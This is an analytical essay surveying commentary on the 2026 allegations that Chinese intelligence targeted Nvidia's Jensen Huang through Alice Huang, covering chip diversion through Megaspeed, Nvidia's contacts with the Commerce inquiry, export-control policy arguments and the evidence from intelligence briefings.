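The inquiry into Megaspeed became a criminal investigation, which could have worse consequences for the company. Headlines saying that the inquiry "halted after" Nvidia stepped in get the order of events right, but they can wrongly suggest that Nvidia got it stopped. A joint statement by the Justice and Commerce departments on 17 November confirms that Justice now leads the investigation and that Commerce had begun examining Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring raised concerns, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe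 Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

Nvidia's email may still have done harm. If Megaspeed was diverting chips and went on buying them, any delay helped it. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) records that Singapore's government asked for American help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance". The chronology also notes that unnamed officials supplied most of the account of the email and the transfer. Some of them may want to shift the blame from their own agency to Nvidia or Kessler.

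Nobody has publicly established why Teter wrote. A supplier might reasonably want to know whether a large customer is under suspicion so that it can stop selling to it, but it might also want to protect a customer worth billions. The questions Teter asked, and what Nvidia did about Megaspeed's orders afterwards, would help show which motive he had. Outlook India reports that Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Nvidia's contacts influenced the case.

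### What Nvidia said about diversion

In May 2025, three months before Teter's email, Huang said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Caro, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). He said that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes and would not fit in a backpack, and that buyers "monitor themselves very carefully". Members of Congress had just proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to build location verification into their products, so that a chip or its seller could confirm roughly where the chip is. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* (2025) presents the bill as a challenge to Huang to prove his claim.

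The point about weight was weak, because smugglers can use freight companies like anyone else. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China within a few weeks that spring. Huang may not have known about those shipments, but "there's no evidence" was harder to defend than "we have seen no evidence" would have been, particularly as BIS had been examining one of his big customers since the year before.

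After prosecutors brought the Super Micro case in March 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, disputed Nvidia's claim that it had been unaware of diversion. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* covers their letter to Lutnick. Huang did not publicly concede that smuggling was happening until his Senate testimony in December.

Caro's explanation is milder than Mowshowitz's. He argues that Nvidia built its business on selling to anyone, without having to know which customers would succeed or where its chips ended up. This served the company well until the chips became strategic goods, and he thinks neither Nvidia nor the government was prepared for that change.

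The November rule on data centres depends on what the exporter knows, so a seller might hope to reduce its obligations by asking customers fewer questions. To prevent this, US export regulations treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. Prosecutors would still have to show that the avoidance was deliberate, which is much easier if someone inside the company had raised concerns in writing.

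### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Nvidia also argues that the sales are good for American security. Developers write their programs for a particular family of chips and its software, and switching to another is slow and expensive. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's products, they will keep building on American technology, and their money will go to an American company. If they can't, they will turn to Huawei, which will have a large market to itself and the revenue to improve its chips. Huang was still defending licensed sales on these grounds in December 2026, according to EconoTimes.

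Buchanan's claim about how Chinese companies train their models supports part of this argument, since it implies that they depend on American chips. Huang sees that dependence as a source of American influence. His critics see the chips as help for a rival, and they doubt that the dependence will last. Scissors (2026), in *US-China*, says that Huang and others "utterly fail to grasp" Xi's intention to make China less dependent on the world, and ignore China's successes so far.

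Even if the argument is right, it justifies only sales that the government has approved, and Huang does not claim that it excuses diversion. But it leaves Nvidia with only a weak motive to prevent diversion. A smuggled or rented Nvidia chip keeps a Chinese developer on Nvidia's software just as a licensed one does, and Nvidia has been paid either way. Someone who sincerely believes that China should run on American chips will probably not be very upset about how China gets them.

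### Shared remedies, different causes

People who blame Chinese espionage and people who blame Nvidia and Washington mostly want the same laws. National Review's editors oppose selling the chips to China, and Stuttaford, who writes for the same magazine, calls the new limits on remote access good and overdue. Mowshowitz also welcomes tighter controls. *Last Chance for Republicans on China* (Scissors, 2026) urges Republicans to pass serious China legislation before the new Congress takes over. Months earlier, Feith had recommended a package of export-control bills to the Senate.

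They would probably set different priorities within that programme. If the main problem is the MSS, the government should put more effort into counterintelligence and into protecting executives like Huang from approaches. If the main problem is Nvidia and Commerce, it should focus more on closing the rental loophole, making chipmakers find out who uses their products, and keeping companies away from the agents who investigate their customers. Vetting Huang's friends, for example, would not have stopped a Chinese company that lawfully rented servers in Malaysia.

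If the MSS did cultivate Jensen Huang, it may have wanted his help in keeping the legal routes open. That possibility is a problem for those who call the spy question secondary, because they assume Nvidia would have behaved the same way without Alice Huang. That assumption is very plausible for the lobbying, since Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in the Chinese market. It is less certain for the email about Megaspeed, her company. If investigators found that she had asked Jensen Huang for help with the inquiry, and that an MSS officer had told her to ask, then Nvidia's conduct would itself be part of the alleged operation.

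## The views that warn against overreaction or doubt the spy story

A smaller group of writers, unlike those calling for tighter controls, denies that the allegation about Alice Huang is a good guide to policy. Some accept that China is after American technology but fear that Washington will hurt itself in response. Others think the talk of spies distracts from something more important, though they disagree about what that is.

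### Castro's case for a narrow response

Castro works for ITIF, the think tank that published the history of Chinese technology theft Lowry draws on, so it would be hard to accuse him of playing down the threat. ITIF's *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (Atkinson, Balbontin and colleagues, 2026) makes more than 100 recommendations for slowing China's advance.

If the allegations are true, Castro writes, China has disrupted one of America's most important technology companies and may have learned sensitive commercial information. The costs so far have fallen on Nvidia and its shareholders. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and in November 2025 it reportedly told state-funded data centres to use domestic ones. If Congress imposed new restrictions that cut Nvidia's foreign sales, it would also push buyers towards Chinese chips. Castro calls this an "own goal"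 in his title because Congress would be adding to the harm to Nvidia and helping China reach its aim.

Castro recognises an obvious difficulty with this argument. Chinese AI companies keep looking for Nvidia's best processors, including in data centres abroad, which they would hardly do if American chips no longer mattered to them. He answers that Beijing has a long-term industrial aim while the companies have an immediate commercial one. That is sensible, but it weakens his argument. If Chinese developers want the hardware badly enough to go abroad for it, limits on access hurt them now, even if the same limits bring Huawei more customers later. Castro doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

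The market losses he cites can't show what new rules would cost either, because investors were also reacting to the scandal and the resignation.

Castro wants enforcement against the particular companies and shipments that give grounds for suspicion, rather than sweeping restrictions. In the case of Megaspeed, for example, Commerce Department officials inspected a facility in Malaysia in 2024 and reportedly found Nvidia hardware still in its boxes. A data centre earns nothing from boxed servers, so the inspectors had reason to wonder whether the equipment was going somewhere else. They could investigate this without changing the rules for any other customer.

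But Megaspeed is also the best argument against relying on enforcement. About two years after the inspection, prosecutors had charged nobody, and Bessent was still complaining that Commerce hadn't blacklisted the company. Megaspeed says it is cooperating with US inspections, and it has hired a US law firm to review its chip inventory and export practices. It may turn out to be innocent, but an enforcement system that takes more than two years to decide about a buyer of billions of dollars' worth of chips protects little in the meantime. Castro could reply that the remedy is more inspectors and faster cases, which would still be cheaper than restricting everyone.

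Enforcement also couldn't have stopped most of the remote access that Stuttaford wants limited, because it was lawful. Castro concedes that the concern is legitimate, so his views and his critics' are closer than they seem. They disagree about how broad a rule on remote access should be, and he thinks the main bills in Congress go too far.

### Hannas and Chang on attempts and effects

Hannas and Chang reach a similar position in their CSET piece by asking what the evidence proves. They readily believe that Chinese intelligence would target Nvidia, because advanced AI chips are scarce, strategically important and under export controls, so they think investigators are right to look into the matter. But they argue that the public record doesn't prove that anyone transferred Nvidia's technology, that Huang did anything to endanger national security, or that the government should change a particular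 policy. Proof that the MSS had tried to reach him would not settle any of these points.

Hannas and Chang apply the same reasoning to a second case. On 3 November, voters favoured restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten American states. OpenAI had published research linking Chinese influence campaigns to the arguments against data centres, and some supporters of the industry said that foreigners had swayed the vote. Hannas and Chang reply that the existence of a campaign doesn't show that it changed any votes. People who live near a planned data centre have their own reasons to object, including electricity prices, water use and noise.

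The comparison is a good one because both outcomes have an ordinary explanation. People dislike noisy neighbours, and middlemen ship scarce servers to whoever pays most. Attempts at Chinese propaganda or spying, even if real, may have made no difference.

Some analysts nonetheless treat the scandal as a lesson about controls. Rostoum (2026), in *The Nvidia Scandal Exposes American Blind Spots*, argues that it underlines the holes in American efforts to keep advanced technology from China. Hannas and Chang could accept that the scandal drew attention to possible holes but deny that it proved they exist. Better proof came on 3 December, when Jensen Huang told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Caro reports that he described the supply chain as "complicated and vast", with leaks along the way. His admission is more credible because he had strong commercial reasons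 to deny the smuggling. It is also the separate evidence of leaks in the controls that Hannas and Chang asked for, since it doesn't depend on whether Alice Huang was a spy.

Hannas and Chang's standard of proof is more questionable when applied to cheap precautions. Gonawela (2026), in *The Nvidia Controversy Should Put Corporations on High Alert*, argues that companies at the centre of the competition with China must now treat protecting their executives and planning for an executive's sudden departure as national security issues. A board can act on that advice without knowing who Alice Huang worked for. It could, for example, require its chief executive to disclose a relationship with a customer's executive, which costs almost nothing and makes sense even if the customer is honest. Barring a company from a large foreign market costs billions, so a government should want much firmer evidence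 first. Hannas and Chang warn against both underreaction and overreaction, so they would probably agree that more expensive measures need stronger proof, but they don't say so.

### Dayen on the financing of Nvidia's customers

In *The Bank of Nvidia*, David Dayen (2026) of the progressive magazine The American Prospect thinks the national security debate is about the wrong subject. He suggests that the scandal became a security story because powerful people in Washington like to see themselves as the country's guardians. In his view, the real issue is that Nvidia uses its new power to control the AI industry in ways that endanger the industry's finances and, with them, the world economy. He compares the company to a bank, where customers who buy chips are in effect making deposits that Nvidia lends against.

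Suppose a young data-centre company wants $10 billion worth of Nvidia chips and has little cash. Nvidia can invest in the company, or promise its lenders to cover the payments if the company can't. The company then borrows the money and buys the chips, Nvidia records the sale as revenue, and the chips serve as collateral for the loan. Everyone gets paid as long as demand for AI computing keeps growing. If demand stalls, the customer can't repay, the chips lose value because other failed customers are selling theirs too, and Nvidia has to cover the payments it guaranteed just as its own sales are falling.

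Duprey (2026), in *"Bank of Nvidia" Has $164.5 Billion Riding on the AI Boom*, puts the company's exposure at that sum and says that some of its guarantees last 20 years. World Socialist Web Site's *Nvidia and Wall Street propose “exotic” money line to continue AI boom* (2026) describes an August proposal for a $500 billion mechanism that would use Nvidia's chips as collateral to help AI firms buy them. Dayen's magazine followed his article with *How the Biggest Financial Crisis Bond Villain Masterminded the AI Bubble* (Tkacik, 2026), which compares the boom to the mortgage bubble of the 2000s. It traces much of the industry's financing to Magnetar Capital, an investment firm that had put together $40 billion of bad mortgage bonds and then bet against them.

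These writers are hostile to Wall Street, and the comparison with the mortgage crisis is hard to prove. At the rate of the October quarter, $164.5 billion is a little over four months' revenue. A company that size could survive heavy losses on its guarantees. However, revenue during a boom overstates its ability to absorb those losses, because the guarantees would fall due mainly in a slump.

Even if Dayen is right about all this, the security questions may still be important, and he doesn't dismiss them. He sees "significant evidence" that Nvidia's most advanced chips reached Chinese AI firms through intermediaries in Singapore, particularly Megaspeed, and he thinks some of the sales probably broke the law. But he agrees with Mowshowitz in rejecting the idea that anyone had to seduce Jensen Huang into making lucrative sales.

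He also repeats an estimate that such sales came to more than a fifth of Nvidia's total revenue. This estimate calls for caution because it comes from Culper Research, a short-seller, which profits when the shares of the companies it writes about fall. Megaspeed's reported purchases equal only about 4% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter alone, so most of the alleged sales must have gone through other companies.

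The financing and diversion stories may be more closely connected than Dayen suggests. A lender who guarantees a customer's debts for 20 years normally wants to know who that customer's clients are, because their payments will cover the debts. Nvidia might plausibly say that it can't follow every server a distributor resells, but it would have more trouble saying this about a data centre whose bills it has promised to pay.

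### Spying among America's chip partners

In *Here's the thing about chip espionage* (The Straits Times, 2026), Han-Wei Liu and Ching-Fu Lin question the assumption that only China steals chip secrets. They write that the members of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on chip and AI supply chains, try to keep their industrial secrets from China but also compete fiercely and snoop on one another.

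Recent cases in Taiwan support these views. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips. *Taiwan takes aim at IP theft as it sharpens its defence stance* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Lo Wei-jen, a longtime TSMC executive, left in 2025 to work for Intel, TSMC's chief American rival, and that Taiwan's government began investigating him that November. Lo had helped TSMC mass-produce three generations of its best chips. *Taiwan Erases TSMC Executive From ITRI Website After He Joined Intel* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the authorities have since begun seizing his shares and property. Saunders found in July 2026 that the biggest current cases in Taiwan were against people working in the United States and Japan, and did not target Chinese companies.

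Ten days later, prosecutors also brought a large case involving China, indicting a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) traces the case to an inquiry into a suspected spy network with links to the Chinese military. Prosecutors charged four former employees in all, and *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026) describes the case as the first such prosecution on the island. That could mean thefts of this kind for China are rare, or that Taiwan has only recently managed to catch one.

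Liu and Lin are right that partners can also be rivals, and their point is a useful corrective to the moral outrage in some American commentary, but it is a weaker argument against export controls. Washington restricts AI chips mainly because of what the Chinese military might do with them, and it would not have that worry if Intel learned how TSMC makes its chips. TSMC would lose business and Taiwan some bargaining power, but the know-how would stay among countries that cooperate with the United States. It also matters who does the spying. The known facts about Lo concern an executive and his new employer, with no American intelligence agency involved, while Alice Huang is suspected of having been sent by a state.

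They also argue that the United States depends on its partners to report suspicious shipments and inspect warehouses, and that governments suspecting each other of poaching engineers may be slower to share information. They add that a company that watches only for Chinese contacts would overlook an employee about to take its secrets to an American competitor.

### Chow on the officials and companies behind the scandal

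Tobita Chow, a progressive analyst of China policy, focuses more on the people promoting the spy story than on the story itself. In *Nvidia's China Contradiction Versus the National-Security Oligarchy*, Chow (2026) argues that many security officials and AI companies want what he calls a merger. The officials hope that AI will give the United States an advantage over China and that rich technology companies will support them politically. The companies want protection from Chinese competitors and from growing hostility at home, and perhaps a Pentagon rescue if the AI bubble bursts.

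Chow argues that Jensen Huang was an obstacle to a harder line on China because Nvidia, unlike most of the US technology industry, could earn large profits there, even though most of its money comes from the American AI giants. Huang therefore lobbied Trump to loosen the controls, and Trump, who already wanted good relations with Xi, listened. In Chow's account, security officials saw the scandal as a chance to punish Huang, make the rest of the industry more obedient and push Trump towards a harder line. Chow adds that some progressives joined in without realising that they were helping the security officials.

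He thinks the cause is a bad one. China's leaders regard the chip controls as an attack on their country's right to develop, he writes, and they responded with their own controls on goods such as rare earths, which American arms makers need. He also objects to the jokes in Silicon Valley and Washington that any woman who looks Chinese is trying to seduce men for their secrets. Besides being offensive, this stereotype can make a story with little evidence feel familiar, and people tend to ask for less proof of what feels familiar.

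Chow infers the intentions of officials and AI companies from their interests, but names no official who planned to use the scandal and no AI company that promoted it. Two weeks later, *Jensen Huang Spy Story Is a Hoax* (Klippenstein, 2026) gave better evidence for the part of the theory about officials. It quotes a former administration official who told the Washington Post that Huang's opponents "wanted to destroy the influence Jensen had over the president". Huang had beaten them in December 2025, when he persuaded Trump to allow H200 sales to China in return for 25% of the chips' value. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were among those who wanted to blacklist companies suspected of diversion. Lutnick, who openly defended the sales, warned that blacklisting the companies would start a trade war.

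There is still little evidence for the other half of the theory. Anthropic's Amodei supports strict controls, but that does not show that the company helped spread the scandal.

Chow's explanation also doesn't fit the dates. He presents the affair as a move by China hawks against a president weakened by the midterm elections of 3 November, but Deutscher (2026) had already relayed the allegation on 29 October, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by a Chinese spy*. The election result therefore can't explain why the story came out, though it may help to explain why Congress took it up so eagerly afterwards.

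Later events only partly fit the theory. The hawks got the new data-centre rule of 16 November, which names the Treasury. But Bessent, one of their leaders, then helped persuade Nvidia's directors to take Huang back, which would be odd if he were trying to purge Huang.

Critics of Nvidia also have grounds for complaint that don't depend on the spy allegation. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026), Teter telephoned Kessler at Commerce in the late summer of 2025 to ask whether BIS had been involved when Singapore detained Alice Huang. The report says that after the call, BIS staff had to send any requests to Nvidia through Kessler and had less freedom to investigate Megaspeed. This is hard to square with the Commerce official's claim that Kessler told the agents to go strictly by the book. If Bloomberg's version is right, it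 would be reasonable to want Nvidia disciplined even without the spy allegation. Chow partly accepts this. He says that Jensen Huang probably can't be trusted with national security, and that the same goes for the other heads of AI companies.

### Who gains from the allegation

In response to such arguments, Hannas and Chang write that an allegation's political usefulness doesn't establish that anyone invented it, orchestrated it or chose its timing. The story's escalation after the elections may justify examining how it spread, but the sequence doesn't show who spread it or why.

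The skeptics are right, because officials who want tighter controls would have promoted a well-founded suspicion and would have been tempted to promote a flimsy one too, so their enthusiasm is little evidence either way.

Asking who gains from the spy story also produces too many suspects. Chow says the security officials gain. Feng, at Newsweek, pointed out that Beijing gains from the uproar in Washington. Palast (2026), in *The so-called affair between the Nvidia chief and the Chinese spy*, calls the story a brilliant cover-up for a chip-smuggling ring, which would make Nvidia the winner because the affair would distract people from the shipments. These writers ask the same question and arrive at three different culprits. At most one of them can be right about who was behind the story, and all three could be wrong.

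The allegation has helped opponents of chip sales to China. Catherine Thorbecke observes in *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (The Straits Times, 2026) that no American argued harder for the sales than Huang, and that ordinary self-interest used to be enough to explain why. Now people look for a worse reason. But the allegation isn't an argument against the sales, because whether they help or harm the United States doesn't depend on who Huang was seeing.

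Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, thinks the scandal has also narrowed the debate. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he complains that commentators take the value of export controls for granted and ask only how Nvidia undermined them. He thinks this suits China hawks and the AI laboratories that want protection from competition. He is right about much of the coverage. But he also says the talk of spies and parties seems "designed" to prevent discussion of the policy. A scandal can have that effect without anyone intending it, and Hannas and Chang warn against inferring intent from an effect.

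### Doubting the motives and doubting the facts

Chow doubts the motives of the people who say Alice Huang was a spy. He never says that she was not one, and his theory would hold even if she confessed. Wolfgang Munchau (2026), in *Beware the Jensen Huang propaganda*, instead doubts the facts, writing that there is "no available evidence, not a shred" that she acted as a Chinese spy. A reader could agree with him and still think that every official involved was sincere.

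Klippenstein connects the two kinds of doubt by claiming that someone's motive led them to change the evidence. According to him, Rubio called Alice Huang a Chinese spy in a highly classified memo he wrote before Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026. The memo's gist later reached The New York Times. The memo drew on CIA reporting, which Rubio restated "in his own more assertive terms", as the Washington Post put it. The Post also reported that CIA officials were not yet convinced that intercepted communications proved she was knowingly passing anything to Beijing.

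If this account is correct, it is much more damaging than a list of people who stood to gain, because it identifies the document in which a politician with a known grievance turned "possibly" into "yes". News stories that rest on the memo would deserve less trust. The strength of the intercepts as evidence would not change, because the National Security Agency collected them before Rubio wrote anything.

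Klippenstein's word "hoax" is too strong. He accepts that Alice Huang plausibly had some contact with the MSS and argues that such contact is common, which makes the evidence ambiguous but not false. He also relies on Attorney General Todd Blanche, who, when asked about her being a Chinese asset, replied "Nobody said that". But Blanche added that the department had reached no conclusion about who she was, so the question was still open. Blanche also serves a president who wanted Huang back at Nvidia, so readers who discount Rubio's memo because of Rubio's politics have similar reason to be cautious about Blanche's remark.

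Dayen writes that Alice Huang "probably wasn't a Chinese spy", but his source is Klippenstein's article, so the two writers count as one opinion on that point.

Munchau offers two arguments. The first is that China's limits on H200 imports fit badly with a plot to get American chips, though they are consistent with Feng's version, in which the aim was influence. The second comes from Desmond Shum, an author based in Hong Kong, who looked at Alice Huang's earlier career and concluded that she was a corporate fixer. Company records, court rulings and stock exchange filings show her in a series of complicated deals, in which intermediaries and layers of ownership could separate the people named on the documents from those whose money was at stake. Shum thinks she simply did the same at Megaspeed.

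His account explains how, without help from an intelligence service, a former television journalist could come to front a company that bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. It doesn't rule out such help, since someone good at hiding who is behind a purchase would be useful to both smugglers and the MSS.

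## Was there an intelligence operation, and did China gain from it?

Part of the argument over whether Alice Huang was a spy is about what the word means. An intelligence officer is on the staff of a spy agency, while an asset is an outsider who gives the agency information or help, whether for money, out of conviction or under pressure. People use "asset" both for a businesswoman who answers questions from an officer of China's Ministry of State Security and for one whom the ministry sent to start an affair with the head of Nvidia. There is fairly good public evidence that Alice Huang passed on some information, but almost none that anyone sent her.

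Even if she was an agent, Jensen Huang may not have known it, and China may have gained nothing. The claims that he knew and that China gained each need separate evidence.

### What the newspapers reported

The New York Times made its strongest claims early. Its 29 October report described Alice Huang as "found to be passing intelligence" to China, according to Deutscher's *US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang* (2026). Within days, other outlets reported that US officials had not concluded that she was a spy. The Times still called her a spy outright on 6 November, according to the extract in Slashdot's *China's Top Spy Agency Recruited Woman Who Targeted Jensen Huang* (2026). The MSS reportedly recruited her to build a relationship with Jensen Huang and gather information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang reportedly targeted by Beijing-recruited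 spy*.

Some of this seems to come from one classified memo. US intelligence reportedly circulated it in the spring of 2026, alleging that she was an MSS asset, according to an AFP report in Gulf News, *Could Nvidia's Jensen Huang be on his way out?* Secretary of State Rubio directed the work on it, according to The Korea Daily's *Nvidia Jensen Huang* (2026), and Lutnick reportedly received it at the Commerce Department, according to Free Press Journal's *Classified US Memo Raises National Security Concerns*. This appears to be the memo that Klippenstein describes. Outsiders know its contents only through unnamed sources. If the memo drew on the CIA's reporting and the Times drew on the memo, all three are one piece of evidence.

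The most specific claim comes from the Times, which reported, based on US intelligence, that she was in contact with an MSS officer. Accounts of that report disagree about when the contact took place. Lowry gives spring 2025 to autumn 2026, while *Alice Huang was in touch with Chinese spy agency while romancing Jensen* (2026) gives early 2025 to mid-2026.

In both versions, the known contact began after the affair, which Jensen Huang says started in the second half of 2024. If the MSS had sent her to him, the contact would probably have come first. The dates fit better with an officer learning of the affair and then contacting her. But a plot is still possible, because American agencies may have begun intercepting her communications only in 2025 and missed earlier contact.

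### What officials told Congress

On 24 November, officials from the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence secretly briefed congressional staff. The Times and the Wall Street Journal both published accounts from unnamed sources. According to Deutscher's summary of the Times's account, the officials "did not dispute" that Alice Huang had gathered information for China, but had no evidence that the MSS had directed her to begin the affair. The Journal's *No Evidence China Orchestrated Jensen Huang’s Affair, Officials Brief Congress* (2026) makes the second point in its headline.

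Kanchwala's *Love, Not Spying* gives more of the Journal's account. The briefers said that the MSS had approached her for information, as Chinese law compels, and that the United States had no indication that she had given it significant intelligence. Officials still disagreed about whether to call her a spy. Some insisted that anyone who passes any information to China is one. Others thought her links were more circumstantial, because many Chinese business leaders have such contact.

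The briefing is better evidence than the earlier articles because four agencies took part and two newspapers reported much the same thing. But it was incomplete, leaving out the most sensitive intelligence and Rubio's memo, which the staff then asked to see. The briefers warned that new information could change their assessment. They also said they "still do not fully understand the role played by Ms. Huang", according to the Times passage in Political Wire's *Officials Brief Congressional Staff on Nvidia Affair* (2026).

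The timing is somewhat suspicious, because the president had helped Jensen Huang get his job back the day before, and the agencies work for the president. But officials trying to suppress the matter would be unlikely to tell Congress that the man believed to be Alice Huang's husband was a Chinese intelligence asset.

Officials who spoke under their own names were more cautious than unnamed ones. Trump echoed Blanche, telling reporters that nobody had determined whether Alice Huang was a spy, according to Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang may not be a China spy* (2026). Both men had political reasons to play the matter down. Jim Himes, a Democrat due to lead the House intelligence committee, had less reason to, but he too acknowledged that Congress had no data tying her to Chinese intelligence, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *В конгрессе не знают о связях Элис Хуанг с китайскими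 спецслужбами* (2026). That can't be literally true, because his committee's staff had just heard about her contact with the MSS. He may have meant that they had seen no proof that she worked for it.

The FBI's position is less clear. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026), the bureau has assessed in recent briefings that US intelligence does not show Alice Huang to be an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence. Xinhua is Chinese state media and cites no document or named official, so this claim should carry little weight until an American source confirms it. The investigations of Alice Huang that Kanchwala mentions are two Justice Department inquiries, one about Megaspeed and one about Super Micro, and both concern chip diversion rather than espionage. *In testimony, Jensen Huang reveals when sexual affair with Alice began* (2026)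 reports that she has not been charged.

### Kang Wei

The briefers called Kang Wei a "more significant" figure than Alice Huang and described him as an MSS asset who was often in touch with the agency. This claim, too, is public only through unnamed people who described a classified meeting. The briefers called him her husband, as did people who know the couple and spoke to the Journal, but the Times calls him a business partner who was "often introduced as her husband".

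Kang had a long career in Chinese finance before anyone connected him with chips. *Alice Huang's Rise* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) traces it through public regulatory documents. In 2004 he came second in a magazine's ranking of China's best market strategists, and at 33 he was running a fund company. He then founded Hexi Investment in Shanghai, where Alice Huang began her career in finance. Hexi moved from trading shares to buying control of listed companies, then into video games, data centres and computing power abroad. *Fraudes, processos e data centers* (Wee, Mozur and Wu, 2026), a Times profile published in Portuguese translation, portrays Kang as a skilful and very ambitious financier who repeatedly tested the limits of Chinese securities law and built ties with officials.

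The $9 billion that commentators quote for Kang's state-backed data centres is the total of proposed investments linked to his companies between 2021 and 2024, according to the Journal's reporting in NDTV's *Alice Huang's Husband Built $9 Billion AI Network With China's Help*. It may therefore include data centres that have not been built. Most of that period came before the affair, so Kang evidently did not need the affair to win official support.

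State backing gave the businessman reasons to keep officials happy, and gave the MSS reasons to talk to him. It doesn't show that he was an intelligence asset, since Chinese governments at every level support data centres.

According to a Journal report that Deutscher cites, Kang had known Jensen Huang for over a decade, and the Journal's headline credits him with introducing the couple. If Kang was an asset, the MSS may have had a way to reach the head of Nvidia before the affair began. An officer could also have asked Kang what Alice Huang had heard, without ever instructing her. The finding that nobody directed her to start the affair therefore doesn't rule out an operation. To judge whether there was one, we would need to know when Kang's contact with the MSS began, what the officers asked him for, and whether they ever asked about Jensen Huang.

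### Denials, and what would count as proof

Tatlow notes in *What Kind of ‘Asset’ Was Alice Huang* that Beijing calls the allegations smears. This denial is almost worthless as evidence, because China would deny an operation whether or not it had happened. The denial could also be narrowly true. If an officer merely questioned a woman who was already seeing Jensen Huang, Chinese officials could truthfully say that they had never plotted to ensnare him.

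Alice Huang has been silent. Tatlow tried to reach her on WeChat and through Megaspeed, without success. Reuters had not reached her by 3 December either, and her whereabouts are unknown. Her silence doesn't count against her, because a lawyer would tell anyone involved in two criminal investigations to say nothing, and if she is in China she may not be free to speak.

An indictment would help because prosecutors would have to name specific acts and dates, but the lack of one would not clear her. The main American law against undisclosed foreign agents applies to people who act inside the United States, and the photographs of the couple together come from Taipei. Prosecutors also dislike revealing intercepted messages in court, especially to charge someone they can't arrest. A chip-smuggling charge would not settle whether the MSS was involved.

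The government could do more by declassifying a summary of the intercepts. The most useful facts would include who contacted whom first, whether the officer gave her tasks or only asked questions, and whether any of it happened before the second half of 2024.

### What Jensen Huang knew

Jensen Huang told the House committees on 1 December that, while he was dealing with Alice Huang, he did not believe she was a spy or an intelligence asset. He also said he did not believe he had ever given her sensitive or confidential information, as The Straits Times reported the same day in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang tells Congress he never gave secrets* (2026).

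Two days later, he told senators that he had met Alice Huang in 2023 and that the affair lasted from the second half of 2024 until earlier in 2026, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO says he was not ‘in love’ with Alice Huang* (2026). Replying to Senator John Kennedy, he said he had seen no red flags in a Chinese woman 20 years his junior buying billions of dollars' worth of his chips.

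By his own testimony, though, Jensen Huang had several warnings about Alice Huang's business. He told senators that he had learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centres, and in June 2025 Nvidia put the company on a "no-sell" list. Late that summer, Alice Huang called him for help when Singapore detained her.

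This was enough to make a careful person ask questions about her, but he could not have learned from it that she was talking to an MSS officer, and a customer can break export rules without being a spy. It is grounds for criticizing his judgment, but it falls well short of evidence that he knowingly helped a foreign intelligence service.

He also hid the affair. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns*, cover his admission that he never reported it. Reuters found that he had misled Teter, the general counsel, and Nvidia's marketing chief, Alison Wagonfeld. In October an Nvidia spokesman told the Times that his dealings with her were "not unusual or unexpected", and Huang let the statement stand. Asked why, he told the Senate, "I did not share that I had sex with Alice."

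Married executives conceal affairs for ordinary reasons, so the concealment is weak evidence that he knew of any link to the MSS. It does make his word less useful, and Teter's contradictions of his testimony weaken it further, although those contradictions may have nothing to do with espionage.

The form Huang completed for a security clearance may matter more. He said lawyers had advised him that he did not have to disclose the relationship on it. The standard American questionnaire asks about close or continuing contact with foreigners to whom the applicant has ties of affection or common interest, which seems to cover an affair with a Chinese customer. The advice could still have been sound if he completed a different form, or did so before the relationship began. Knowing which form he completed, when he completed it and what he told the lawyers would resolve the question.

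The best evidence of what he knew would be the couple's messages to each other and anything she told the MSS officer about him. If she reported that he suspected nothing, that would help to clear him.

### The board's investigation

Joon H. Kim and his firm are running the investigation for Nvidia's independent directors. The board opened it in response to reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang, so its scope includes espionage.

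Kim's team should be able to read company email, examine Nvidia's devices, and compare Megaspeed's prices and delivery dates with those of other customers. It can also interview employees, who risk their jobs if they refuse. But private lawyers can't subpoena outsiders, so they can't make Alice Huang or Kang answer questions or force Megaspeed to open its books. They can see intercepts or Rubio's memo only if the government agrees. The team is therefore much more likely to find out whether Nvidia gave something away than who Alice Huang worked for.

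When the directors reinstated Huang, they published no findings from Kim's work and relied on the officials' assurance about national security. The next day, the agencies told congressional staff that they did not fully understand Alice Huang's role. Officials could have been honest both times, since they might have been confident about him and unsure about her. But they could not have ruled out every risk from a relationship they did not yet understand. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also urged the board to keep investigating, which he would have had little reason to do if the assurance had settled the matter.

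The directors' satisfaction with his candour is also hard to assess. They may have meant that he was frank with them in November, after misleading his general counsel earlier. A published report from Kim would show what they knew, especially if it listed the records and witnesses his team could not get.

### Secrets, sales and policy

No public evidence shows that China obtained a valuable secret through Alice Huang. The agencies told Congress they knew of no significant intelligence she had passed on. According to Xinhua, the CIA said available reporting did not clearly show that she had any sensitive national security information.

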